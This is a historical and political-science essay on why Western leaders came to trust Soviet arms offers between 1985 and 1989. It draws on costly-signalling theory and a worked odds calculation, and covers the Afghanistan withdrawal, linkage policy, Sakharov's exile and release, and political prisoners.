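# Non-military evidence that made Soviet arms offers believable, from Afghanistan to glasnost

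## Why an arms offer from a distrusted state is hard to believe

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985. Over the next four years he repeatedly proposed cutting missiles and troops, and in December 1987 he signed a treaty with the United States that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. In the same years his government freed political prisoners, relaxed its control of the press, withdrew its army from Afghanistan and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without using force to save them. Many Western leaders who had distrusted Soviet offers in 1985 believed them by the end of 1989. Scholars still disagree about which of these changes persuaded them.

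Ronald Reagan, US President from 1981 to January 1989, came to office opposed to the arms treaties of the 1970s. George Shultz, his Secretary of State from 1982, ran the American side of the diplomacy. Eduard Shevardnadze, a party chief from Georgia with almost no diplomatic experience, became Soviet foreign minister in July 1985 and dealt with Shultz from then on.

Western governments in 1985 had to decide whether Gorbachev's offers reflected a change of aims or a manoeuvre. Soviet leaders would have proposed cuts whether they wanted to live in peace with the West or only wanted to slow American rearmament, set Western Europe against Washington, or rest the Soviet economy before the next round of competition.

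### What an offer can tell an observer

Political scientists usually simplify this problem by assuming two types of state. A security-seeking state prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, while an expansionist state (often called "greedy" or "hostile" in formal models) prefers to exploit the other side's restraint. Each government knows its own type but has to guess its rival's.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, put simple numbers on these preferences. A security-seeking state gets 2 if both sides show restraint, 1 if it cheats a restrained rival, 0 if both cheat and −1 if the rival cheats it. An expansionist state gets 2 for cheating a restrained rival and 1 for mutual restraint, and its other values are the same. Let *t* be the chance that the rival is security-seeking, and suppose that a security-seeking rival will show restraint and an expansionist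 one will cheat. Restraint is then worth 2*t* − (1 − *t*) to a security-seeking state and cheating is worth *t*, so restraint is the better choice only if *t* is above one half. Two states that both want peace can therefore go on arming against each other for years if each thinks the other is more likely to be expansionist than security-seeking.

A promise of peace is worthless as evidence if a state planning an attack would make the same promise. Theorists call such statements cheap talk because making them requires no sacrifice. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), an article comparing how leaders and intelligence agencies judge an adversary's intentions, describes the usual remedy, which is to look for acts that use up resources the state cannot recover or that limit what it can do later.

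A costly signal here means an act that a peaceful state is clearly more willing to take than an expansionist one. Expense alone is not enough, because a lavish peace congress costs an expansionist government as much as a security-seeking one. The act is informative because of the difference in willingness. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) builds a theory of reassurance on this difference and discusses Gorbachev's policy as a case. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

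A state gives up almost nothing by announcing an arms offer, so the announcement alone is weak evidence of its intentions. Carrying out the offer is stronger evidence, because it removes weapons that an expansionist state would want to use, but that may happen years later, and the proposer can attach many conditions. A hostile government might offer to ban the weapons in which its rival leads, expect a refusal, and gain credit with the rival's voters.

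The size of the first step also poses a problem. An expansionist state will readily take a small step, because the deception may win it a bigger prize later, but a security-seeking state may not dare to take a large one. Kydd argued that there is always a middle range that avoids both problems, however deep the distrust, though the first step must be smaller when trust is low. Yoder and Haynes tested his model on people playing the game in a laboratory. As the model predicts, players with peaceful preferences recognised each other best at middling stakes. But the effect was much weaker than the theory implies, players stayed unsure of each other even after the most informative signals, and low initial trust substantially reduced cooperation. Laboratory play differs greatly from diplomacy, but the last finding suggests that cooperation would have been difficult in 1985, when trust between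 Washington and Moscow was very low.

Yarhi-Milo also describes a third type of state, between the expansionist and the contented. An opportunistic state would like a better position but will not pursue it while it expects to lose too much by trying. Such a state could sincerely offer arms cuts in hard times and abandon them when conditions improved, so Western sceptics could fear a reversal even if they believed Gorbachev was honest.

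Yarhi-Milo expects hawkish observers to discount even reassuring acts that require sacrifice, seeing them either as deception or as merely the result of economic and domestic pressures. She treats this as a psychological tendency, but it can also be sound reasoning, and some arithmetic shows when.

### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an observer sees a 10 per cent chance that a rival state is security-seeking, which is odds of 1 to 9. The rival then makes an arms offer, which the observer expects from 90 per cent of security-seeking states and 60 per cent of expansionist ones. The offer multiplies the odds by 1.5 (90/60). Next, the rival pulls its army out of a foreign war, which the observer expects from 60 per cent of security-seeking states but only 20 per cent of expansionist ones. The withdrawal multiplies the odds by 3.

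| Event | If security-seeking | If expansionist | Odds afterwards | Chance that the rival is security-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Arms offer | 90% | 60% | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| Leaving a war | 60% | 20% | 1 to 2 | 33% |

An arms offer barely changes an observer's view of a distrusted state, because nearly every peaceful state would make one and so would most expansionist states. The withdrawal from Afghanistan changes it far more, even though many peaceful states would not manage it, because far fewer expansionist states would. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely a peaceful state is to take the step than an expansionist one.

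If the withdrawal came before the offer, the final estimate would be the same, but the offer would add more to it. The withdrawal would raise the estimate from 10 to 25 per cent, and the offer would then raise it to 33. The offer would add eight points, rather than the four it added for a deeply suspicious observer, because the rival's other conduct would already have partly persuaded the observer. Since 33 per cent is still below the 50 per cent that the payoffs in the game require, a cautious government would want more evidence before it relied on the rival's restraint.

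Sceptics object that an expansionist state might make the same moves if it were short of money. Missiles and wars are both expensive, so a nearly bankrupt state of either type would want to cut back on both. Suppose the observer knows the rival is in this position, and that 95 per cent of security-seeking states and 90 per cent of expansionist ones would then make the arms offer, while 90 and 80 per cent respectively would withdraw from the war. The offer raises the observer's estimate that the rival is security-seeking from 10 to 10.5 per cent, and the withdrawal then raises it to just under 12. Both acts may be as painful to carry out as before, but they now do little to distinguish the two types.

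The problem is milder when the observer does not know whether the rival is short of money. Multiplying the odds twice treats the offer and the withdrawal as independent evidence. If a shortage of money makes both more likely, the offer is already some evidence of a shortage, and the chance that an expansionist state will then withdraw is higher than 20 per cent. Counting acts of restraint is therefore a poor way to judge a rival. An observer has to ask whether each act would have happened anyway for reasons other than peaceful aims.

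### Arms moves or wider conduct

There are two main explanations of what persuaded the West. One is that Soviet arms moves did, meaning the proposals, cuts and treaties that concerned weapons or troop numbers. A state that scraps missiles gives up some of its ability to attack, and it is hard to think of more direct evidence of its intentions. The arms offers of 1985 may have been little more than words, but on this view trust grew as Soviet proposals led to actual reductions, with weapons destroyed under inspection.

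Another explanation is that Soviet arms offers became believable mainly because of what the state did outside its arms policy: how it treated its critics, its press and its neighbours, and how it handled the war in Afghanistan. The political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue in general terms, in an article summarised in Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, that domestic choices often build trust better than arms cuts because they reveal intentions without exposing a state to exploitation. Some of this conduct is also harder to explain by a lack of money, since freeing a dissident saves almost nothing. But a government might free one to obtain Western credit, so economic need remains a possible motive.

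"Non-military" evidence here means evidence from outside arms policy, even when it involves soldiers. The withdrawal from Afghanistan was a military act, but it put no limit on Soviet weapons or on the size of the Soviet army. It was evidence about whether Moscow would go on using force against a neighbour. So was the fact that Soviet tanks stayed in their barracks in 1989. A cut in the number of Soviet troops in Europe, by contrast, is an arms move, even if the government announces it in a speech about freedom. Yarhi-Milo groups the signing of arms treaties with withdrawals from foreign interventions, as costly behaviour distinct from changes in military strength. Her grouping suits a study of which signals observers notice, but here it would hide the distinction between arms policy and wider conduct, which is where the two answers differ.

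### Sakharov's argument for openness

The best-known argument for the second answer came from the Soviet Union's most prominent dissident, Andrei Sakharov, well before Gorbachev took power. Sakharov was a physicist who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The authorities banished him to the city of Gorky in 1980 and let him return in December 1986.

Sakharov's *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence & Intellectual Freedom* (1968) argued that freedom to obtain information and debate it without fear is the only guarantee against the mass myths that demagogues turn into dictatorship. His other main thesis, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Andrei Sakharov and human rights*, was that division threatened mankind with destruction and that only cooperation under intellectual freedom could save it. He asked the Soviet leadership to pass a press law ending irrational censorship and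 to grant political prisoners an amnesty. The essay circulated in typescript at home and in more than 18 million copies abroad within two years, and he lost his security clearance because of it.

Sakharov's essay discussed peace and freedom together but did not yet claim that international trust depends on an open society. In the memoir extract published as Time's *Sakharov*, he called that claim "a further step", which he took later. Efrem Yankelevich, who worked with Sakharov for many years, places it in the early 1970s, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev were pursuing détente, the relaxation of tension between their two countries. In 1973 Sakharov warned that détente without democratisation would be dangerous, because the West would help a closed state overcome its economic difficulties and end up disarmed beside a heavily armed neighbour that could hide whatever it liked.

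Sakharov made the argument most fully in his Nobel Peace Prize lecture. The Soviet authorities refused to let him travel to Norway, and the Sakharov Foundation's *Peace, Progress, Human Rights* recounts that on the day of the ceremony he was standing outside a courthouse in Vilnius, trying to get into another dissident's trial. In *Peace, Progress, Human Rights*, Sakharov (1975) called disarmament and international confidence "inconceivable without an open society", by which he meant freedom of information and conscience, the right to publish, and the right to travel and to choose one's country. He also argued that disarmament needs international inspectors, who can work only in a society that lets outsiders look. He saw that a state could use an arms agreement as a manoeuvre, since a deal that covered only Europe might free forces for the Chinese border. He therefore wanted every country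 to declare its military strength first, and then to level and reduce it in all regions together.

Yankelevich identifies three arguments for the doctrine, of unequal strength. One is that a state which threatens its own citizens will threaten its neighbours. This is plausible as a tendency, but it is not always true. Franco's Spain, which Sakharov listed in 1968 among the dictatorial police regimes, repressed its critics for three decades after 1945 without invading a neighbour, and the United States was an open society when it fought in Vietnam. Another argument is that citizens with rights can monitor foreign policy and military spending, and will not let a government put the economy on a war footing in peacetime. This would constrain a government only as long as those rights last.

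A government finds it harder to plan aggression in secret where information moves freely. Openness is therefore evidence of a state's intentions, and it also makes an arms offer more believable. In the illustrative calculation, 60 per cent of expansionist states make the offer, partly because they expect to cheat unseen. If a free press and resident inspectors cut that figure to 30 per cent, the offer would raise a suspicious observer's estimate of the chance that the state is not expansionist from 10 per cent to 25 per cent, rather than to 14 per cent.

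When Gorbachev took over in March 1985, the Soviet Union provided no non-military evidence that would make its arms offers believable. Censors still reviewed newspapers before publication, most citizens could not leave the country, and the dissident Andrei Sakharov was in his sixth year of internal exile in Gorky.

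## 1979 to 1986: how Soviet conduct discredited Soviet arms offers

Much of the distrust that Gorbachev met in 1985 dated from the winter of 1979, when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan kept the SALT II arms treaty from reaching a vote in the US Senate. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had signed the treaty, the second from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in June 1979. It capped the number of long-range missiles and bombers on each side, and ratification required 67 of the 100 Senate votes. In late December Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, killed its president and replaced him with another communist. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the treaty.

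The White House (1980) announced that Carter still thought the SALT II treaty served American security, but that the invasion of Afghanistan had made it "inappropriate at this time" to consider it. He and Congress would use the delay to assess Soviet "actions and intentions". The missile limits were the same ones Carter had accepted in June 1979, but his opinion of the Soviet government had changed.

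SALT II was already in difficulty before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A week before the troops moved, Carter (1979), in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*, was still answering concerns about the treaty's terms and the shift in the military balance. Mohr (1980), in *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway*, reported for the New York Times that informal polls of uncommitted senators had pointed to a possible defeat even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. Reagan, then running for president, said the invasion had given Carter a convenient way to avoid losing. After the invasion, Mohr found wide agreement that senators would reject the treaty if they debated it early in the year, and they never voted on it. The invasion ended the remaining chances of a treaty that might have failed anyway.

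Both governments informally observed the SALT II limits for several years after hope of ratification had faded, and Gorbachev went to his first summit with Reagan, at Geneva in November 1985, hoping for a renewed American commitment to them (Savranskaya 2014, *Bringing Down the Walls*).

Carter said the invasion had changed his view of Soviet aims more dramatically than anything else during his presidency. He was struck that Moscow had sent its own army in force into a previously nonaligned country, which he called a radical departure from its behaviour since the Second World War. Yarhi-Milo finds that Carter did not necessarily reason from what the Soviet Union stood to lose by invading. Brezhnev's claim that the Afghan government had invited the troops also offended Carter personally, because he believed the two of them had reached an honest understanding when they signed SALT II in Vienna.

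Cyrus Vance, Carter's Secretary of State, kept his earlier opinion of the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. He considered the invasion an aberration with a mainly defensive motive, and he doubted that the Soviet Union had long-term ambitions in the region beyond Afghanistan. Vance thought a frightened government might well invade to save a failing ally on its border, whereas Carter thought such an invasion pointed to an expansionist government.

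### Linkage, from Kissinger to the Jackson-Vanik amendment

Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, welcomed the postponement of SALT II, saying that Carter's administration had "embraced linkage in a lavish way". Linkage means making agreement in one field, such as arms, depend on behaviour in another, such as human rights or regional wars. Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had made it a method of American diplomacy in 1969. In a letter summarised in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969-1976, Volume I*, Nixon told his defence secretary that the Soviets could not expect to benefit from cooperation in one area while exploiting tension in another.

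Nixon chiefly wanted Moscow to press North Vietnam to negotiate an end to the war, and he offered progress on détente and strategic arms in return. In March 1972 North Vietnam launched an offensive, largely with Soviet supplies, and Nixon and Kissinger decided to threaten to cancel the coming Moscow summit. The summit still took place in May, and the two countries signed the first SALT agreement there while the war went on. Linkage gives a government leverage only if it can do without the deal, and Nixon wanted the agreement too, so withholding it would have hurt him as well as the Soviet leaders.

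Kissinger used linkage to obtain Soviet help abroad and had little interest in promoting democracy inside other countries. Members of Congress extended linkage to the Soviet government's treatment of its own citizens. In August 1972 that government began charging educated emigrants for their degrees, sometimes the equivalent of tens of thousands of dollars. The charge fell mainly on Jews who wanted to leave for Israel or the United States. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to American trade law. It denied ordinary tariff rates and government credits to communist countries that refused their citizens the right to emigrate or taxed them heavily for leaving (Pregelj 2005, *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*). The president could waive the ban if he had assurances that the country's practice would improve. Moscow had stopped collecting the charge by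 the end of 1972, but it regarded the law as interference in its domestic affairs and in January 1975 declined the trade benefits on those terms.

Whether the amendment helped or harmed would-be emigrants is still disputed. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Laws to Reduce Soviet Bars to Emigration Under Attack* reports that 12,877 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1971, 34,933 in 1973 and only about 20,700 in 1974. A later JTA report, *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, gives a figure of 13,221 for 1975. Critics blame the amendment for the fall, but the fall began a year before the amendment became law. The CSCE's *Religious Persecution in USSR, Part 1* (1985), the record of a congressional hearing, gives figures of more than 51,000 for 1979 and under 1,000 for 1984. The amendment was in force in both years, so it cannot by itself explain either number. Emigration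 rose and fell with the general state of relations. Because Moscow could allow or stop emigration as it pleased, a rise was weak evidence of any lasting change in its aims.

### The 1983 directive and Shultz's four-part agenda

Reagan set out his own conditions in the White House's *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983), a secret order of 17 January 1983 also known as National Security Decision Directive 75 (NSDD-75). Richard Pipes, a historian on his staff, drafted it after a review of Soviet policy that the State Department describes. Reagan gave American officials three tasks: to contain and over time reverse Soviet expansion, to promote a more pluralistic system inside the Soviet Union within the "narrow limits" available, and to negotiate agreements on a basis of strict reciprocity. He wanted change inside the country because he believed that Soviet aggressiveness had "deep roots in the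 internal system". Sakharov had similarly linked repression at home to danger abroad.

The directive treated arms control as secondary. Reagan expected the overall state of relations to influence what arms negotiators could achieve, and he told officials to resist any Soviet attempt to return to an agenda focused mainly on arms. He wanted Moscow to withdraw from Afghanistan, allow repression in Poland to ease and address American concerns about human rights. His officials were not to yield to pressure to "take the first step". If a summit took place without changes in Soviet conduct, they were to make clear that relations had not improved.

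The directive was much less specific about what Moscow would get for complying. Better Soviet behaviour might bring wider economic contacts between the two governments, but those contacts could not change the basic direction of American policy. Better relations required a change in Soviet conduct, but the directive did not specify how much change would be enough.

That same month Shultz proposed another way of dealing with Moscow. According to the historian Stephan Kieninger, his proposal was the first to set out what became the administration's four-part agenda: arms control, regional conflicts, human rights and bilateral relations. The United States would seek verifiable arms cuts to equal levels. Afghanistan was the main regional conflict, and human rights covered emigration and the treatment of dissidents. Bilateral relations meant practical business, such as consulates in Kiev and New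 York, a renewed cultural agreement and long-term grain sales.

Kieninger sees this as the end of linkage. Shultz expected that solving small problems would make the large ones easier, and he did not want the occupation of Afghanistan to block a treaty on missiles in Europe. Kieninger contrasts him with Carter, who alarmed the European allies by cutting almost all ties with Moscow after the invasion. Shultz still raised human rights and regional wars alongside arms. Bad Soviet conduct would bring complaints and slow the growth of trust, but it would no longer end the arms talks.

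On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people aboard. Soviet officials at first denied responsibility. Reagan called the attack a massacre, but he still sent his arms negotiators back to Geneva within days, and Shultz kept an appointment in Madrid with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. The talks continued until November, when Soviet negotiators walked out because new American missiles had begun to arrive in Western Europe.

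Reagan could condemn the Soviet government and keep negotiating because talks did not commit him to anything. In 1980 Carter had needed 67 senators to approve a signed treaty, which required far more confidence in Moscow than sending a delegation to Geneva. The airliner case therefore shows that Soviet conduct no longer decided whether Americans would talk. It is weak evidence of whether they would have believed a Soviet offer, since neither side made an offer that autumn that the other wanted to accept.

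### Three arms offers, August 1985 to October 1986

Gorbachev made three large arms offers in his first nineteen months in power, while his wider conduct changed little.

| Arms offer | War in Afghanistan | Political prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to nuclear tests, August 1985 | More than 100,000 Soviet troops in the country, in one of the heaviest years of fighting | Sakharov on hunger strike in a Gorky hospital, where staff were force-feeding him |
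| Plan to abolish nuclear weapons, January 1986 | No withdrawal under way | Sakharov still in Gorky; the Jewish activist Anatoly Shcharansky in a labour camp until a prisoner exchange in February |
| Reykjavik summit, October 1986 | A partial withdrawal announced in July; most troops staying | The dissident Yuri Orlov just freed, in a settlement that also covered an American journalist accused of spying; Sakharov still in Gorky |

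Moscow freed few dissidents in this period, and it did so through bargains, so the releases looked more like concessions than changes of policy. Savranskaya reports that before the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev was willing to free both Orlov and Sakharov as long as nobody publicly linked their release to American demands.

Gorbachev announced at the end of July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined it. American officials replied that a pause would do Moscow little harm because it had just completed a busy round of tests, and that the United States had no adequate way to verify a ban. Reagan instead invited Soviet experts to observe an American test in Nevada.

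The halt, as first announced, required very little sacrifice from Moscow. But Gorbachev extended it several times, and the Soviet Union carried out no tests until February 1987, although the United States kept testing throughout. By the time of Reykjavik he had given up more than a year of weapons development, which an expansionist state would have been reluctant to do. American policy still did not change, but the administration had reasons to keep testing that did not depend on whether it trusted Gorbachev. It wanted tests for new warheads and for research connected with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop a defence against nuclear missiles. Its refusal to stop is therefore not proof that no arms move could persuade Washington while the war and the repression continued.

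The Geneva summit in November 1985 produced no major agreement. Yarhi-Milo reports that in December Reagan said, publicly and privately, that he had yet to see a break with past Soviet behaviour and believed Gorbachev was still dedicated to traditional Soviet goals.

Gorbachev's next offer was far more ambitious. On 15 January 1986 he proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. In the first stage the two countries would remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe and halve their strategic forces, provided that both renounced weapons in space, which for the United States meant giving up SDI. Savranskaya and Blanton show in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the plan came from the Soviet General Staff. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and a small group of officers had a draft ready by the middle of 1985 and waited for a good moment to present it.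 When Gorbachev returned from Geneva, where he had learned that Reagan also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, they judged that the moment had come.

The West had solid military reasons to suspect the plan. Abolishing nuclear weapons would have preserved Soviet superiority in conventional forces while removing the weapons NATO used to offset it, including the Pershing II missiles in West Germany that Soviet leaders especially feared. Soviet planners also had reasons to dislike nuclear war in Europe. Their doctrine called for advances of 150 kilometres a day, but General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 had found that troops could not cover even 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that radiation would kill most of them. A general would have welcomed abolition on those grounds whether he hoped to win a conventional war or had concluded that war in Europe was senseless.

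Even men close to Gorbachev disagreed about the plan. Anatoly Chernyaev, who soon became his foreign policy aide, wrote in his diary that January that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race at all costs, but in his memoirs Chernyaev regarded the plan as mainly military propaganda. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, later admitted that it contained "elements of propaganda", although he thought Gorbachev really wanted to end the Cold War.

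In his public reply on 24 February, Reagan addressed the missiles in Europe and set most of the rest of the plan aside. He said that abolishing nuclear weapons would also require correcting the imbalance in conventional forces, full compliance with treaties, the peaceful settlement of regional conflicts and a demonstrated Soviet commitment to peaceful competition. He was objecting to Soviet conduct as well as to the terms of the offer. In March Gorbachev complained to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the West was treating his plan as propaganda.

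The two leaders met again at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, after the Chernobyl reactor accident had given Gorbachev a new sense of urgency. He again proposed eliminating nuclear weapons in stages and was ready to make concessions on missiles in Europe. Reagan and Shultz accepted the goal of total abolition, but Reagan insisted on continuing to develop and test SDI. Gorbachev would not agree to tests outside the laboratory, and the two leaders went home without a deal.

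Reagan repeatedly offered to share the missile defences with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines. He was judging a promise about weapons by American trade policy. The United States had long restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries, and Reagan's 1983 directive had called for tighter controls. American officials had similarly been judging Soviet promises by Soviet conduct in Afghanistan.

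### Why the offers failed to persuade

Some of the resistance to Gorbachev's offers had nothing to do with trust. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Reagan and Shultz took the abolition plan seriously, but the rest of their government and NATO allies staunchly opposed it. Many opponents thought nuclear weapons kept the peace in Europe, and they also disliked abolition when Reagan proposed it. A freer Soviet press or a withdrawal from Afghanistan would not have met their objection. They needed military steps, namely cuts in Soviet tanks and troops.

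American intelligence analysts doubted Gorbachev's motives mostly because of Soviet military strength and economic weakness. Yarhi-Milo examined the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agreed written judgments of the US intelligence agencies. In 1985 the analysts wrote that Moscow wanted to use arms control to limit the modernisation of American forces. In 1986 they named fear of SDI as the main motive for Gorbachev's approach to the West and treated his arms initiatives as propaganda. They rarely used non-military behaviour as evidence of Soviet aims, so Sakharov's continued exile can explain little of their scepticism.

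Yarhi-Milo judges that Gorbachev's proposals of 1985 and 1986 required too little sacrifice to be strong signals. That is fair for the abolition plan, which committed him to nothing unless the United States also agreed, but less so for the test halt once he had extended it. Gorbachev had not yet made a large unequal concession or changed much in his wider conduct. Either could explain why his offers were doubted, and the evidence from this period cannot separate the two.

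SALT II makes it easier to tell the two explanations apart, because Soviet conduct worsened while the treaty's terms stayed the same. Bad conduct could clearly damage an arms agreement. That does not show that good conduct could make a weak offer believable, and no evidence from before the end of 1986 does either.

Reagan's distrust comes closest to supporting the view that wider Soviet conduct discredited Soviet arms offers. During 1986 he began to see a better attitude in Gorbachev's policies, but he still said he had "no illusions about the Soviets or their ultimate intentions". He liked to say that nations arm because they mistrust each other, rather than the other way round. He still discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik while Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan, but he would not give up missile defence, which he regarded as insurance against cheating. When he began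 in 1987 to name the steps that would persuade him that Soviet aims had changed, he asked Gorbachev to leave Afghanistan, release certain dissidents and let more people emigrate and worship freely.

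## 1986 to 1989: Sakharov's release, political prisoners and emigration

Andrei Sakharov was the best-known of the dissidents whom American officials asked Moscow to free. He had criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, and in January 1980 police took him to Alexander Rekunkov, the deputy prosecutor general. *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (2023), a translation from the dissidents' underground bulletin, A Chronicle of Current Events, describes the meeting. Rekunkov showed him a decree stripping him of his state awards, and Sakharov wrote on it that he had deserved them and would not give them back. Rekunkov then told him that he was going to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, and that his wife, Yelena Bonner, could go with him. He let Sakharov phone home, and the telephone in the flat went dead as soon as the call ended.

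Sakharov had been exiled to Gorky without a trial. A policeman sat outside his door there, and officials read his letters. In August 1984 a court sentenced Bonner to five years of exile in Gorky too, which cut his main link with Moscow.

In October 1986 Sakharov wrote to Gorbachev. *Andrei Sakharov's Historic Letter to Mikhail Gorbachev* (Glezin 2025) prints the full text. Sakharov called his banishment unlawful and reminded Gorbachev of his work on the hydrogen bomb and on the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. He pledged to make no public statements except when, in Tolstoy's words, he "cannot remain silent", an exception that could cover almost anything he cared about.

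Anatoly Marchenko, a labourer who had written a famous account of Soviet prison camps, was then on hunger strike in Chistopol prison for better conditions for political prisoners and an end to repression. He died on 8 December, aged 48. Sakharov learned of his death the next day from a foreign radio broadcast he could barely hear through the jamming.

On 15 December two electricians and a KGB agent arrived at the flat to install a telephone. Gorbachev rang the following afternoon. In the memoir extract published by Time, Sakharov recalls Gorbachev telling him he could return to Moscow with his wife and "go back to your patriotic work". Sakharov thanked him, told him that Marchenko had just been killed in prison, and asked him to free everyone convicted for their beliefs. Gorbachev replied that he had already released many and that there were "all sorts of people" on Sakharov's list. He did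 not accept that all their convictions were illegal.

About 200 foreign reporters and old dissidents met Sakharov's train in Moscow on 23 December. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Unrepentant Sakharov returns to Moscow* (1986), he told them he would keep speaking out and called the war in Afghanistan "the most painful point of our foreign policy". His criticism of the war had led to his exile nearly seven years earlier.

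### Why Gorbachev freed him

Marchenko's death probably did not force Gorbachev to release Sakharov, although many people in the West thought it had. Glezin reports that the Politburo took the decision in principle on 1 December, a week before Marchenko died, and that Sakharov and Bonner said in 1987 that the death and the release were unrelated.

The Soviet archives contain evidence that the leadership released Sakharov out of political calculation rather than a change of heart. A secret paper of 9 December 1986, translated in the Bukovsky Archive's *Release Sakharov & Bonner* (2017), recommended his return because it would have "fewer political costs" than his continued isolation. Yegor Ligachev of the Politburo, KGB head Viktor Chebrikov and the president of the Academy of Sciences signed it. They hoped that scientific work would keep Sakharov away from politics and expected the KGB to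 deal with any trouble he caused in Moscow.

A government with no intention of tolerating critics could have written such a paper. But Andrei Grachev, a party official who worked on the question with Gorbachev's ally Alexander Yakovlev, recalled that they had to call the exile inexpedient rather than lawless because the document had to get past the KGB. The surviving documents therefore cannot establish what Gorbachev wanted. He later said that he could not lead the country towards democracy while keeping a man like Sakharov in exile.

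The participants also disagreed about Western influence. Yakovlev insisted that foreign pressure only delayed the release, because the leadership did not want to be seen giving way. Bonner credited Western scientists and politicians, along with reformers in the Politburo who wanted to look more civilised abroad. The secret paper partly supports her, since it lists continuing Western interest in the "Sakharov problem" among the reasons for letting him return.

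If Gorbachev freed Sakharov partly to please the West, the release was weaker evidence of peaceful aims. Western governments could not read the secret papers, but they could see that Sakharov went home without a prisoner exchange, that he criticised the Soviet war in Afghanistan within minutes of arriving, and that nobody arrested him for it.

### A gesture or a change of policy?

Two months earlier, before the Reykjavik summit, Shultz had complained that Soviet human rights policy consisted of "high-profile gestures", according to JTA's *On the Eve of the Reagan Gorbachev Summit*. The National Conference on Soviet Jewry, an American organisation that counted emigrants every month, agreed. According to JTA's *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low* (1987), it counted only 914 Jews leaving in 1986, the year Moscow released the activist Anatoly Shcharansky to great publicity. That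 November, Moscow issued a decree that it claimed would liberalise emigration, but in practice the decree tightened the rules.

Sakharov's release impressed people whom earlier releases had not. Shultz wrote in his memoirs that it affected some of Gorbachev's harshest critics because of Sakharov's moral authority. Mervis reported in *Sakharov Release May Bolster Ties with West, Say Activists* that Western scientists who had campaigned for Sakharov generally saw it as a bold move.

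The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, was much more suspicious. Its paper *Soviet Human Rights Under Gorbachev*, written early in 1987, warned that the release might be propaganda. The foundation regarded how a government treats its citizens as a crucial sign of its intentions, and the paper quoted Reagan's remark that foreign powers cannot trust a government that breaks faith with its own people. But the foundation thought one release was too little evidence of Soviet intentions while the authorities were still imprisoning other activists.

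Richard Schifter, the assistant secretary of state for human rights, argued in a memorandum to Shultz, *Human Rights in Gorbachev's Second Year*, that Gorbachev had opened local government to public criticism and loosened control of culture mainly to revive the economy. He said that changes in other areas of free expression were smaller and owed more to public relations. A reform that Gorbachev wanted for domestic reasons was unlikely to be a trick played on the West, but a healthier economy would also be useful to an expansionist state. The public relations measures were even weaker evidence that Moscow could be trusted, since they might end once they had served their purpose.

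Gorbachev soon went beyond individual cases. On 2 February 1987 the authorities pardoned a large group of political prisoners by decree, and a foreign ministry spokesman, Gennady Gerasimov, put the number freed at 140. The émigré bulletin Vesti iz SSSR could not confirm how many had been released. Its *Release of a large group of political prisoners (February 1987)* (2019) notes that the flow of new names almost stopped after the first few days, and disputes Gerasimov's claim that everyone freed had asked for a pardon. A pardon implied guilt, and the laws against anti-Soviet speech stayed in force until 1989, so the government could have started sending dissidents to the camps again.

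It did not do so. Schifter estimated in May 1988 that only a few hundred people were still in prison for political or religious activity. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Jail Fewer Dissidents, U.S. Says*, he said police now held protesters for a few hours and then sent them home. By the end of that year the State Department had counted more than 600 releases since November 1986, according to JTA's *Emigration of Soviet Jews Hit a Nine Year High in December*. The department believed that those released included every prisoner it knew of who had been convicted under the political and religious articles of the Soviet criminal code.

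Sakharov's position improved too. Gorbachev had said Sakharov could never travel abroad because he knew state secrets, but a photograph on sakharov.space shows him in Paris on 10 December 1988 with the French prime minister and the Polish opposition leader Lech Wałęsa.

### Sakharov and the missile defence condition

Less than two months after his return, Sakharov publicly opposed Soviet arms policy at a large international forum on disarmament, which the Soviet government held in Moscow from 14 to 16 February 1987. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had offered missile cuts only together with limits on SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme. Sakharov argued that Gorbachev should separate the two.

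Sakharov thought SDI would never protect the United States from a well-armed opponent. The Soviet Union could attack the satellites or overwhelm the system with decoys and extra warheads, for much less than the Americans would spend building it. He compared it to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. He argued that Moscow could therefore agree to deep missile cuts without waiting for limits on SDI. If the Americans deployed it anyway, the Soviet government could stop the cuts and be no worse off. He expected that real reductions would make Americans less interested in SDI. He also repeated his old argument that lasting trust requires an open society.

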